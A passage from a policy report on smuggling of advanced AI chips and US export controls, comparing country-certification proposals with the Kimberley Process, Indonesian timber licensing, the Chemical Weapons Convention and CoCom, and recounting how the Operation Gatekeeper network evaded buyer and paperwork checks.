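BIS also threatened governments that tolerate evasion. It said it would watch for such countries and consider restricting imports from them, imposing new license requirements for chips, or lowering their status in the US export control system. It could also blacklist the people and companies involved or temporarily ban exports to them. The import restrictions would be the biggest change, because they could affect a country's trade in goods unrelated to AI. Which countries face these measures depends largely on how BIS distinguishes those that tolerate evasion from those that are unable to stop it. Malaysia, for example, seizes servers at the airport but cannot say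 who imports them, and an American official could cite either fact when judging whether it tolerates evasion.

The rules differ for the United Arab Emirates. Chips going there also need a license, unless the transaction involves only certain preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS presumes approval for other transactions. So the United States already grades countries unilaterally by how much it trusts them.

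The cost to the five countries is uncertain. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimates that the restrictions could lower Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in its worst-case scenario, in which data centers suffer six months of disruption and developers postpone a quarter of ongoing construction. That is a small share of Malaysia's annual growth of around 5%, but the effect would be more significant for the data center industry. Data center and cloud projects together accounted for more than a third of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026.

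### Whether smugglers just change routes

BIS has extended the list before, in October 2023, when it widened the license requirement for advanced chips to 43 countries, partly to stop Chinese buyers from using transshipment points, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Many of the best-known alleged cases since then have involved Malaysia or Singapore, neither of which was among the 43. Smugglers may have moved there to avoid the new rule, or they may have preferred the two countries all along for their busy ports and growing data centers. Nobody has the counts from before and after the rule that would show which explanation is right.

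Restricted chips can also pass through countries other than the five. C4ADS found shipments that had traveled through India. Fedasiuk says that other markets are missing from the list, and he calls Brazil the outlier on it, though he notes its weaker rules on disclosing who runs a company. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) points out that the final rule named neither Norway nor South Africa, although the news site The Information had reported that the list would include both.

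Lists also take time to write. Bloomberg described a draft covering Malaysia and Thailand in July 2025, 16 months before BIS issued the final rule, so smugglers had plenty of warning. The Secretary of Commerce can now add a country after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, which should be quicker.

Smugglers can't move a route to just any country, however, because they need a buyer whose order looks believable. An order for 5,000 servers from a country with hardly any data centers would alarm even a careless seller. Their best alternatives are therefore countries where the data center industry is growing fast. Unfortunately, a license requirement also burdens honest buyers most in those countries. Extending the requirement to them one by one may raise the price of smuggled chips and shrink the shipments without ending the trade.

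The new requirement is weeks old, so there is no evidence yet on how smugglers have responded. An early sign that smuggling is shifting to countries outside the list would be a jump in server imports to one of those countries without a matching increase in data centers or electricity demand.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that when countries act alone, they leave gaps between their jurisdictions, where circumvention tends to happen. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have addressed this by requiring licenses worldwide. Another option is to give countries a reason to close the gaps.

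### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would set minimum standards for regulating advanced AI and audit whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them. The proposal mainly concerns the safety of AI models and excludes military systems, but it would also affect the chip trade.

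In one version of the standards, each country would license its AI developers and any data center with more than a set number of advanced chips, such as 1,000. Data centers would have to account for every such chip they bought and refuse to serve unlicensed developers. If Malaysia were certified, it would therefore have the list of importers it now lacks.

Member countries would enforce the standards through trade. They would refuse AI products if any part of the supply chain involved AI from an uncertified country, and they could also refuse to export chips and other inputs to such countries.

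The strongest version would make these bans a condition of certification, so that a member that kept trading with uncertified countries would lose its own certificate. Trager and colleagues want this because international agreements often fail when a violator has to be punished, since each government would rather leave the confrontation to others. Under this rule, a government that did nothing would risk its own market access, and members would have to organize to avoid enforcement.

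Similar arrangements exist in other industries. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well countries oversee aviation, and the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the United States if its oversight falls short. Foreign ports may refuse entry to ships from countries that violate international maritime standards. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, checks both countries' laws and their results, and puts countries with weak controls on a gray or black list.

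Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the task force's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but concede that its effect on money laundering is hard to assess. They also note that aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers grew several thousandfold. Aircraft improved enormously over those 75 years, however, so audits can account for only part of the gain in safety. The precedents are good evidence that market access can get governments to change their rules, but weaker evidence that the rules then achieve their purpose.

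AI is also harder to stop at a border than an airliner. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is difficult to control and expect that trade rules would have to change. A member could probably block an AI service that a well-known company sells openly, but it would struggle to tell whether an engineer had used an uncertified model to design a car part, because the part would look the same either way. To cover such parts, the import ban would need supply-chain certificates, which would also be difficult to verify.

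### When a country would join

In a hypothetical example, a country sells $10 billion worth of AI products abroad each year: $4 billion to the United States, $3 billion to the European Union and $3 billion to China. Complying with the standards would cost it $5 billion a year, including the regulator's budget and the customers its companies would have to turn away. As a first approximation, the country joins if staying out would lose it more revenue in member markets than compliance would cost.

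If all three markets are members, staying out costs the country $10 billion, so it joins. If China is not a member, staying out costs only $7 billion. The country still joins, but the net benefit of joining falls from $5 billion to $2 billion.

Because China is not a member, Chinese customers might buy some of the products that members refuse. If they bought $3 billion worth, staying out would cost the country only $4 billion, and it would no longer join. Joining would also require the country to stop exporting chips to China. If that trade brings in $1 billion a year, the total cost of joining rises to $6 billion.

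| Situation | Loss from staying out | Cost of joining | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three markets are members | $10 billion | $5 billion | Join |
| China is not a member | $7 billion | $5 billion | Join |
| China also buys $3 billion of refused products | $4 billion | $5 billion | Stay out |
| Joining also ends $1 billion of chip exports to China | $4 billion | $6 billion | Stay out |

The ban on chip exports could make joining worthwhile again. If losing American chips would cost the country's data centers another $6 billion a year, staying out would cost $10 billion even in the last row of the table, and the country would join. This threat depends heavily on the United States being a member. If the United States were the missing market instead, the organization would lose both its largest customer and most of its power to withhold chips.

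Revenue also overstates what a country has at stake, because a company that loses a sale saves the cost of making the product. With a profit margin of 20%, $10 billion in lost sales means $2 billion in lost profit, which is less than the cost of compliance even if every large market is a member. Governments care about wages and tax receipts as well as profits, so the right figure is somewhere between lost profit and lost sales. A real estimate would have to account for how easily the workers and companies could turn to other business.

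Trager and colleagues warn that if a few key markets left the agreement, others could follow in a cascade. Each departure would make it easier for the remaining members to leave, and the member closest to indifferent between staying and leaving would go next. Trager and colleagues expect that the agreement, if it survived at all, would then fall back to a weaker version with voluntary enforcement.

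China is the country most likely to stay out of a certification scheme for chips. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for receiving chips but not sufficient, since governments also restrict exports for other reasons. China could therefore meet every standard and still not get the chips, which removes one of the main rewards for joining. The designers of a scheme meant to make AI safer would want China to join, while the US controls are meant to keep it from getting the best hardware. It would be hard for one certificate to serve both purposes.

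### Objections to certifying countries

World Trade Organization rules limit discrimination between countries' goods, so members would need a legal basis for their bans. Trager and colleagues point to two exceptions. The first covers measures that protect life and health, as long as they are not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. The second covers action that a state considers necessary for its essential security. A ban may still have to pass a necessity test. A WTO panel would weigh the importance of the goal, how much the ban contributes to that goal and how much the ban restricts trade, and would ask whether a less restrictive measure was reasonably available.

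They think that bans based on international standards would probably be allowed under trade law if the bans were effective. That condition would be hard to meet, because AI hidden in a supply chain would be difficult to detect. A ban that blocked a country's online services but missed everything else would restrict a lot of trade for a small gain in safety. The import restrictions that BIS has threatened would be harder to defend on this basis because no international standard supports them, so the United States would probably rely on the security exception instead.

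A certifier could also become a political weapon, since whoever controls the audits can cut off a rival's trade. Trager and colleagues recognize that powerful states disagree more about AI than about aviation or nuclear proliferation. They suggest reserving some board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology, while giving other countries a voice. They also suggest the certifier could be an independent nonprofit or a public-private partnership instead of a UN body.

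These arrangements might persuade the United States and China to take part, but they would also give the most influence to the two countries with the most reason to deny each other certification. A certifier controlled by one government has a simpler version of the same problem. BIS, for example, treated the United Arab Emirates favorably partly because of a military partnership.

Countries with leading AI companies may also fear that foreign inspectors will steal secrets. Under the proposal, national regulators would inspect their own companies, and the international organization would audit the regulators. This would protect secrets, but outsiders would have the least information about the most important companies.

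If the great powers can't agree, they may form rival blocs. Trager and colleagues say that starting with a club of like-minded countries could make it easier to reach agreement quickly and share sensitive information, but outsiders would see the club's standards as less legitimate and be less likely to follow them. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could begin and let trade incentives draw in the rest. That works if the club offers a much bigger market than the rival bloc. The country in the example sells $7 billion to the United States and the European Union and $3 billion to China, so it would lean toward a Western club. A country with the opposite trade pattern would lean toward a Chinese one, and its airports would be the obvious place to send smuggled servers.

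Few smaller countries can afford a regulator that understands advanced AI. Trager and colleagues propose that the organization could monitor companies on a government's behalf, leaving the government to impose penalties. Pooling the work would be cheaper than having every country build its own agency. But it would not make up for the trade a country loses by complying, so it would help governments that want to comply but lack the means more than those that profit from the status quo.

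Aviation offers a model for this kind of help. After a 2016 audit of the Kyrgyz Republic, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and France, Britain and Singapore hosted donated courses. In December, Malaysia asked for the names of the companies importing Nvidia's chips, which would cost far less to provide. BIS now collects many of those names through license applications and monthly reports.

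## What certificates for diamonds, timber, chemicals and Cold War electronics achieved

Four certification and licensing schemes that predate AI chip controls ran long enough to judge. The Kimberley Process certifies rough diamonds to stop rebels from selling them to pay for wars. Indonesia licenses its timber as legally harvested under an agreement with the European Union. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade in chemicals that weapons makers need. During the Cold War, a committee of Western governments called CoCom used certificates to keep computers and electronics from the Soviet bloc. The diamond and chemical schemes also restrict trade with non-members, and Trager and colleagues hope similar restrictions will draw countries into certification for AI.

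### Diamonds and the Kimberley Process

In the 1990s, rebels in Angola and Sierra Leone financed their wars with diamonds. In 1998, the UN Security Council banned trade in Angolan diamonds unless a certificate confirmed that they came from government-held areas, and it imposed similar sanctions on Sierra Leone two years later. The rebels smuggled their diamonds into neighboring countries that required no certificate of origin (Binzel, Fehr and Link, 2024, *Can International Initiatives Promote Peace?*). The Kimberley Process, which formally began in January 2003, closed most of this gap by requiring certificates from every member.

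Each shipment of rough diamonds between members now travels in a tamper-resistant container with a numbered certificate. The certificate identifies the exporter and importer, the diamonds' weight and value, and their country of origin if they all share one. An authority in the exporting country issues the certificate, and one in the importing country must require it and confirm that the shipment arrived. The scheme's rules, reproduced in the EU's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (2002), only recommend that importing officials open the parcel and check the diamonds against the certificate.

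Members of the Kimberley Process may not trade rough diamonds with non-members, so a producer outside it has almost no lawful buyers. The scheme has 60 participants representing 86 countries, according to Asianet Newsable's *Kimberley Process Plenary Meeting Concludes with Key Institutional Decisions* (2026). They account for about 99.8% of world production, according to the UK government's *Conflict Diamonds and the Kimberley Process*.

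The checks on where stones come from are much weaker. An official can certify a diamond's origin reliably only if somebody knows who dug it up, but *Critical “Loupe” Holes* (Crouse, 2023) notes that fewer than 10% of diamond miners in the Democratic Republic of the Congo have official permission to dig. If members suspect that a government is certifying smuggled stones, they can send a review mission, but only with that government's consent.

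The limited information about a diamond's origin often disappears after the first sale. Beevor explains in *A Blunt Tool for a Delicate Task* (2024) that a trader in Dubai who imports a certified stone does not have to pass on the original certificate when reselling it. The trader can sort stones from several countries into a "mixed origin" parcel, and almost nobody oversees what goes in. The scheme also covers only rough diamonds, so a smuggler who has a stone cut and polished needs no certificate.

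### Smuggling from the Central African Republic

The Kimberley Process suspended the Central African Republic in May 2013, two months after rebels seized the capital. By late 2014, UN experts estimated that smugglers had taken out 140,000 carats of diamonds worth $24 million, according to the campaign group Global Witness (2014). Officials in Antwerp seized 6,634 carats that had false certificates and very probably came from the country. The seizure was equivalent to about 5% of the estimated total.

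Legal exports fell from 365,917 carats in 2012 to 118,044 in 2022, even though members had begun letting parts of the southwest export again in 2015. One expert told Beevor that smugglers took only 10–20% of the country's diamonds before the suspension. A former UN investigator said that after it, most illicit sellers declared 10–20% of their stones and took the rest over the border. These are informed guesses, but they fit the fall in official exports.

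The war was partly responsible. Miners may dig for weeks without finding a diamond, so they depend on buyers who pay for food and equipment in advance. The fighting drove many of these buyers into Cameroon, and the suspension then left those who remained without lawful customers. Smugglers weren't paying these advances, so they offered miners better prices. Large undeclared shipments then passed through Cameroon's trading hubs into the legal supply chain, according to the campaign group Partnership Africa Canada, cited in Bloomberg's *Central African Conflict-Diamonds Entering Cameroon, Group Says*.

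Inspections also made lawful trade less attractive. Until 2019, parcels from the reopened areas sometimes waited one to three months in the capital for inspectors to approve them. Buying houses ran short of cash and sold only some of their diamonds legally. The Kimberley Process then replaced these inspections with photographs that experts reviewed after export. The experts checked whether each parcel had the mix of sizes and colors typical of the permitted areas. The photographs were often poor and months late, and some experts suspected smugglers of imitating the expected mix. By the time anyone could object to a parcel, traders had dispersed the stones.

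Action against a single company may have worked better. In 2015 the UN sanctioned Badica, one of the Central African Republic's largest diamond-buying houses, after Belgian authorities found diamonds believed to come from rebel-held mines. The stones had arrived through Dubai with a certificate giving the Democratic Republic of the Congo as their origin. Badica agreed to more training and stricter checks on its suppliers, and the UN lifted the sanctions in 2021. Former UN investigators said that other companies had also bought from rebels, but that they had enough evidence only against Badica.

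### Whether diamond certificates reduced fighting

The diamond certification scheme was meant to reduce wars, so weak checks do not prove that it failed. Binzel and colleagues divided Africa into squares about 55 kilometers wide and compared the 689 where miners are likely to find diamonds in riverbeds with the rest of the continent. Before the scheme, battles occurred in 8.6% of the diamond squares in an average year. Between 2002 and 2005, when members were introducing certificates, that rate fell by 5.5 percentage points relative to the other squares, a drop of more than half.

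The end of the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone in 2002 could by itself have caused the drop in violence, but Binzel and colleagues found that the drop did not depend on those two countries. It was still 4.5 points when they compared squares within the same country and year and added other controls. They found no similar change in areas suitable for mining gold, which the certificates did not cover. Some rebels may have left the diamond fields to fight elsewhere, in which case the study would overstate the reduction in violence. Its data end in 2013, so it offers little evidence about the Central African suspension.

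Certificates may reduce fighting even if smuggling continues, because rebels who can sell only to smugglers may earn less from each diamond. This effect is limited in the Central African case, where armed groups also tax gold, food and road traffic and so can replace some of the lost diamond income.

*Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer to today’s mineral governance*, by the Belgian research institute IPIS and several campaign groups, argues that the diamond certification scheme hides problems. It says governments have little reason to report weaknesses because they want buyers to trust their certificates. Members stopped only a handful of shipments from the two countries they embargoed, according to the paper, while hundreds of thousands of carats got through. The paper favors requiring companies to investigate their own supply chains, with independent audits.

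Ahmed Bin Sulayem defends the scheme in *Indispensable integrity*. He chaired the scheme in 2025 and runs Dubai's commodities free zone, so he has a stake in the argument. He says that conflict diamonds fell from 4–15% of the market to less than 1%, and that national laws provide a minimum standard which companies' own checks can build on. He considers consensus slow but necessary to get sovereign states to take part. He also defends the members' decision to lift the Central African embargo, arguing that lifting it favored monitored trade over smuggling.

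The market-share figures are weaker evidence for his case than the study of battles. The share would have fallen anyway when the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone ended, and it includes only diamonds that finance rebels against a legitimate government, not those that finance a government's own violence. Members again failed to agree on a wider definition at their meeting in December 2026, according to IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition*. IPIS is therefore right that the certificate guarantees buyers less than they may think, but its preferred alternative would not by itself make a neighboring country refuse uncertified stones.

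### Indonesian timber and buyers who need no license

In November 2016, Indonesia began licensing timber bound for the European Union under the EU's Forest Law Enforcement, Governance and Trade (FLEGT) program. A FLEGT license certifies that the wood meets Indonesia's legal requirements, including controls along the supply chain. Bodies authorized by the Indonesian government issue the licenses, and officials in the importing country match each one to its shipment. European importers of licensed wood don't have to check its legality themselves.

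The underlying system covered 99% of Indonesia's logging concession area by 2019, according to the *Indonesia Timber Legality Risk Dashboard* (2022) from Forest Trends, an American nonprofit. Forest Trends warns that corruption, particularly among local officials, can undermine the system. The checks nevertheless start in the forest, well before the wood reaches a port.

The EU also accepts timber from countries without such an agreement, but importers must investigate that wood themselves, so a license saves them work. Exporting countries therefore have less reason to sign an agreement than to join the Kimberley Process. Negotiating an agreement takes years, partly because the two sides have to define "legal" timber. Of the eight countries implementing agreements in June 2024, only Indonesia had started issuing licenses, according to Mongabay (2024).

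Exporters of illegal wood can also look for less demanding customers. Between 2001 and 2013, the EU, the United States and Australia halved their imports of tropical timber, while imports by China and India held steady and then grew. The volume of world trade in that timber fell by only 13%. But the EU's general ban on illegal timber took effect in March 2013, so it cannot have caused most of the shift, and demand in China and India was growing anyway.

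People in the timber trade between Indonesia and the United Kingdom told Giurca (2013) that exporters were already diverting tropical timber to countries with looser rules. British buyers were also replacing it with oak. A buyer that refuses timber can therefore reduce its own imports without reducing logging, if exporters sell the wood elsewhere.

The study *Analyzing the impact of EU's legality requirements policies* estimated that the EU's timber regulation reduced trade in tropical sawnwood by 0.21%, and that partnership agreements like Indonesia's reduced it by 0.05–0.07%. These effects are small, and they are hard to interpret because trade statistics do not separate legal wood from illegal wood. Exports also fell from countries that signed agreements, so the reduction may include sales lost by honest exporters.

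In economic simulations of the EU's newer deforestation rules, restrictions by the EU alone mostly shifted trade to markets such as China and the Middle East, with limited effect on forests. The effect was much larger when all importing countries imposed restrictions. Such models depend on assumptions about how easily exporters can find other buyers, but the direction of the result is plausible.

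Indonesia has reduced this problem by requiring legality papers for timber exports to every market. Shipments to countries outside the EU carry a V-Legal Document, which gives much the same assurance as the European license, according to Preferred by Nature, a nonprofit that certifies timber. An Indonesian company therefore cannot lawfully avoid the system by selling to a buyer that doesn't ask for a license. The gap remains for wood from other countries and for wood that leaves Indonesia illegally.

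Demand from strict buyers can also affect what a company sells to its other customers. Mongabay's *EU deforestation law nudges timber trade, Indonesia probe shows, but risks persist* (2026) reports that some Indonesian suppliers have changed their practices across all their products in anticipation of the EU's deforestation rules, although others will probably send their less sustainable wood elsewhere. There is little evidence from the forests themselves. Mongabay's *How effective is the EU’s marquee policy to reduce the illegal timber* (2024) describes a review that found only three studies of whether the EU's timber agreements reduced illegal logging. Two reported progress in Indonesia, but the review also found that compliance with forest laws remained limited.

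Transshipment is also a problem for timber. *EUDR Won’t Stop Illegal Timber Arriving via Singapore & Hong Kong* (Wood Central, 2025) cites Forest Trends specialists who say that illegal timber reaches European ports through Singapore, India and China, and that the EU's ranking of countries by deforestation risk will do little to stop it. A country with almost no forest can still be a good place to disguise where wood came from.

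### Chemicals and the pressure to join a treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, bans chemical weapons and sorts the chemicals involved into three lists called schedules. Schedule 1 contains weapons such as sarin and some of their direct ingredients. Members may send these chemicals only to other members, and only for research, medicine or protection against chemical weapons. They must notify the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, 30 days before a transfer.

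Schedule 2 of the Chemical Weapons Convention contains chemicals with some commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and some inks. The convention has barred members from trading these with non-members since April 2000. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in large quantities. Members can still sell these to non-members, but the exporter's government must first obtain an end-use certificate from the government of the receiving country. In the certificate, the receiving government lists the chemicals' types and quantities, what they are for, and the names and addresses of the end users, and promises that nobody will use the chemicals for weapons or send them on to another country.

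A government's certificate is stronger than a buyer's statement because an official has to take responsibility for it, but a government that wants chemical weapons may willingly sign one. The OPCW inspects declared chemical plants in member countries. End-use certificates are required for exports to countries outside the treaty, where the OPCW has no right to inspect and so cannot check them. Even among members, the imports that one country declares often do not match the exports that others declare.

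The treaty gave states a commercial reason to join before the trade restrictions took full effect. For the first three years, members could still sell Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members under an end-use certificate. US chemical manufacturers lobbied for ratification, warning that staying out could cost them up to $600 million a year in export sales. The Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect. Membership grew from 87 states at the start to 193, leaving only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan outside.

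It is hard to say how much of this growth the trade rules caused. Many of the states that joined have little chemical industry, and most had no wish to own chemical weapons. The American case is good evidence that companies will lobby for a treaty when their exports depend on it. But the trade rules did little to move governments that saw a military reason to stay out. Syria stayed out for 13 years after the ban on Schedule 2 trade began, then joined in 2013 under threat of American airstrikes after a sarin attack. Investigators later found that Syrian government forces had used chemical weapons again after the country joined.

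### CoCom's import certificates and the neutral countries

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, operated from 1949 to 1994. Its members eventually included every NATO country except Iceland, along with Japan and Australia. They agreed on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet Union, its allies and China, and each country enforced the lists through its own laws.

A West German factory that wanted to buy an American computer on the list asked its government for an import certificate and promised to bring the computer into the country and not to re-export it without permission. The factory sent the certificate to the American seller, who included it in an application for an export license. When the computer arrived, West German customs could issue a delivery verification certificate, which went back through the seller to the American licensing office.

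This involved both governments in the check. If the factory later broke its promise, West Germany could prosecute it under West German law, so American investigators did not have to rely on their own legal authority abroad. Delivery verification could also reveal that a computer had never arrived. But it confirmed only that the goods had entered the country, so a buyer could collect the certificate and divert the computer the following month. American officials also requested verification for only some shipments.

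The members could not rely on this system in countries outside the committee. Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland all traded with both sides, and their companies could buy Western electronics and resell them to the East. Switzerland had restricted some of this trade since the early 1950s under an informal arrangement with the United States, but neutral governments did not want to appear to join a Western embargo.

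Smugglers also routed goods through several countries. In 1983, West German and Swedish customs officers seized parts of an advanced American VAX computer on its way to the Soviet Union. The machine had first gone to a company in South Africa, another country outside CoCom. Each leg of the route could look like an ordinary sale, as a server's first shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia can today.

Exporters in member countries could still file false paperwork. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers, with control equipment from the Norwegian company Kongsberg. Toshiba Machine had told Japanese officials that the machines were simpler models it was allowed to export. Japan and Norway both belonged to the committee, so this was a verification gap among its own members, and it came to light only through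 a former insider's tip.

In the 1980s, the United States offered neutral countries easier access to its technology if they adopted controls comparable to CoCom's. Austria, Sweden and others tightened their rules because their industries needed American components. The offer was also more attractive than an appeal to join the Western side of the Cold War.

Soviet computers remained years behind Western ones, but it is hard to know how much of the gap CoCom caused, since central planning also held back Soviet industry. In 1987, a US National Academy of Sciences panel estimated that export controls had cost the American economy about $9.3 billion in 1985. When the Soviet Union collapsed, CoCom's members lost their common reason for bearing such costs and disbanded the committee.

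### The four designs compared

The table below sorts the four schemes by how much of the market each one covers and how well anyone checks its certificates.

| | Weaker verification | Stronger verification |
|---|---|---|
| Wide coverage | Kimberley Process: nearly all producers belong, but traders can hide where stones came from | Chemical Weapons Convention: nearly all states belong, and inspectors visit declared plants |
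| Narrow coverage | CoCom: neutral countries stayed outside, and checks largely stopped at delivery | Indonesian timber licenses: auditors check the supply chain, but large markets accept unlicensed wood |

These placements are relative. Corruption weakens Indonesia's checks, and the OPCW missed parts of Syria's program. CoCom's coverage also improved as neutral countries cooperated.

The US controls on AI chips most resemble CoCom. Their main target, China, is a large buyer that accepts uncertified goods, and officials rarely confirm where a chip is after delivery. Copying the Kimberley Process would add more members but would not help officials locate chips after delivery. China would also have little reason to join a scheme designed to deny it chips, whereas a diamond producer gains a market by joining Kimberley.

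### How AI chips differ

AI chips come from a few factories, mainly in Taiwan, so a regulator could start with a nearly complete record of production. No government has such a record for diamonds dug from remote riverbeds. Any certification scheme for chips would have to include Taiwan, so the scheme's legal form matters. The Chemical Weapons Convention is open only to states, and most governments do not recognize Taiwan as one. The Kimberley rules are more flexible, and the EU's list of participants includes Taiwan as a separate customs territory.

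Each chip also has a serial number, and recent ones have a cryptographic identity, a built-in secret key that can be used to verify which chip it is. A diamond trader can mix stones from several countries or cut them beyond recognition, but a smuggler who alters a chip that much will probably destroy it. But the identity does not reveal who is using the chip, and it helps only if somebody keeps records and checks them.

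Chips are worth a lot for their weight, but much less than diamonds. The 140,000 carats smuggled out of the Central African Republic weighed 28 kilograms and were worth about $860,000 per kilogram. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so at $400,000 it is worth roughly $3,000 per kilogram. That is easily enough to pay for air freight and several middlemen on a long smuggling route. But a large cluster, unlike a parcel of diamonds, is too big to carry through an airport by hand. Chip smugglers usually need freight companies, warehouses and customs declarations, and each of these gives investigators a chance to find them.

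Chips also have a short useful life. An H100 loses value as faster chips arrive, so its smuggler has less time to find a buyer than a diamond smuggler, who can wait years. Seizing a shipment, or delaying it by even a year, can therefore deprive the smuggler's customer of much of the benefit, and buyers who rely on smuggling have to do it again with each generation to keep up. Delays also hurt honest buyers. A data center that had to wait three months for an inspection, as some diamond parcels did, would have a reason to look for a supplier that skips the paperwork.

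## Checking buyers and papers before a shipment

Before an AI server ships, its seller is supposed to classify it, screen everyone involved in the sale, find out who owns the buyer, and check whether the buyer's stated use makes sense. Officials or auditors can then compare the license, export filing, invoice and waybill. Any of these checks can catch a careless smuggler, but court records from Operation Gatekeeper, a US investigation into a network that bought Nvidia chips inside the United States, describe in unusual detail how more careful smugglers got past them.

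### Operation Gatekeeper

On October 10, 2025, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others knowingly exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers, and more than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped fund the scheme.

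The business magazine The Wire China reports that Hsu initially agreed to buy about 7,000 chips from the computer maker Lenovo for $160 million. The chips that reached China were probably worth much less, because that was only the initial agreement and US agents intercepted some of the shipments.

Hsu's first order, in October 2024, was for 60 H100 baseboards (circuit boards that each hold up to eight chips) and cost $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen, and a courier flew the boards from New York to Hong Kong through Singapore. For the next order, he named an AI company in Thailand, where exports did not need a license at the time. BIS agents stopped that shipment in Atlanta in February 2025 because its papers misclassified the goods, according to the security news site CyberScoop.

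The rest of the case is still an allegation. Prosecutors say the network switched to warehouses around New York, where workers hired by Fanyue Gong covered Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, Sandkyan. Agents acting on a tip detained about $30 million in equipment in May 2025. Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, allegedly sent employees to inspect the goods and helped prepare a false explanation for BIS. Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty and were awaiting a jury trial in Houston as of March 2026. Hsu had agreed to cooperate with the authorities, and his sentencing had been set for February 18, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*.

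Lenovo told The Wire China that it had made a standard domestic sale to a customer that falsified its identity and paperwork. Nothing in the court documents indicates that Lenovo took part in the scheme. A domestic sale needs no export license, so only the seller's own checks applied until somebody tried to take the chips abroad.

### Classifying the item

Under the rules in force during the scheme, BIS controlled a data center chip if its TPP was at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with enough computing power per unit of chip area. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

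An honest seller rarely misclassifies a well-known chip, because the manufacturer has already classified it. Officials searching export filings have a harder job, because the classification code depends on how the chip is packaged. A chip sold alone usually falls under 3A090 and one on a baseboard under 4A090. Some Super Micro servers with A100 chips fall under 5A002.z, a category mainly for encryption equipment. A search for the first two codes would miss those servers even if the exporter had filed honestly.

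The alleged smugglers avoided all three codes. In *Criminal Complaint*, BIS agent Fox (2025) alleges that for two months a New York shipping company filed exports of "adapters", left the classification field blank and declared that the goods needed no license.

Price could have exposed these filings. Hsu paid about $180,000 for each H100 baseboard, far more than an adapter would normally cost. An exporter who declares a lower value contradicts the original seller's invoice, but a customs officer can't notice this without the invoice, which is in another company's files.

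Opening the box helps only if the officer can recognize a baseboard, because the new stickers carried false model and serial numbers that would have matched the false paperwork. The chip's built-in cryptographic identity would still have been correct, but an officer would have to power up the board to check it.

### Screening the parties

The seller next compares the names of the parties to the sale with government blacklists. Besides the Entity List, BIS keeps lists of military end users, companies it has been unable to verify, and people who have lost their export privileges. The Treasury has its own sanctions lists. Software can search all of them in seconds.

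A smuggler can get past a search of restricted-party lists with an end-use statement that names an unlisted company. The name will clear even if the company knows nothing about the order. The best independent check is to contact the named end user, using details from a company registry instead of those the buyer supplied. A complicit company would still confirm the order, but the smuggler would have to find one and trust it.

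The exporter and freight companies need checking too. The adapter filings named a Colorado company as the exporter. When agents visited its address, they found a co-working space where nobody knew the company. A freight forwarder could have discovered this with a phone call. The agents also could not identify a valid bank account or any business activity for the company, and the contact on the shipping papers worked for a technology company in Shenzhen.

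### Finding the owner

A buyer whose name raises no concern may still belong to a restricted company. For advanced chips, the main safeguard is the headquarters rule, which requires a license for sales to Chinese companies and their subsidiaries anywhere in the world, as The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains. The seller therefore has to identify the buyer's ultimate owner.

A buyer might submit a false ownership chart that leaves out owners higher up the chain. Company registries that record shareholders can reveal the missing owners. So can disclosures by parent companies listed on a stock exchange, which often have to name their subsidiaries. Neither source helps much if the registered owner is standing in for somebody else.

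Fortune Global, the Hong Kong logistics company behind Hsu's second order, had one registered owner, Wang Lei. Reporters at The Wire China found that its website had been set up with an email address from Shengda, a logistics company in Shenzhen, and that a supplier had listed Fortune Global as a Shengda subsidiary in regulatory filings. Similar research would not have helped Lenovo, because Hsu never told it that Fortune Global was the buyer. A Hong Kong address would have triggered the license requirement whoever owned the company.

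In September 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions of its blacklists to foreign companies in which listed parties own at least 50%. Previously, a legally separate subsidiary of an Entity List company could buy goods that its parent could not, unless BIS had listed the subsidiary too.

The 50% rule adds together stakes held by different listed parties, so it covers a company owned 30% by one and 20% by another, according to the National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*. It also applies through chains of ownership. If a listed company owns 60% of a second company, which owns 50% of a third, the rule covers the third, even though the listed company's indirect stake in it is only 30%.

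The rule applies based on ownership, not control. A listed company could own 49% of a business and appoint most of its board without triggering the rule, though a careful seller would investigate. The rule also excludes companies in the United States.

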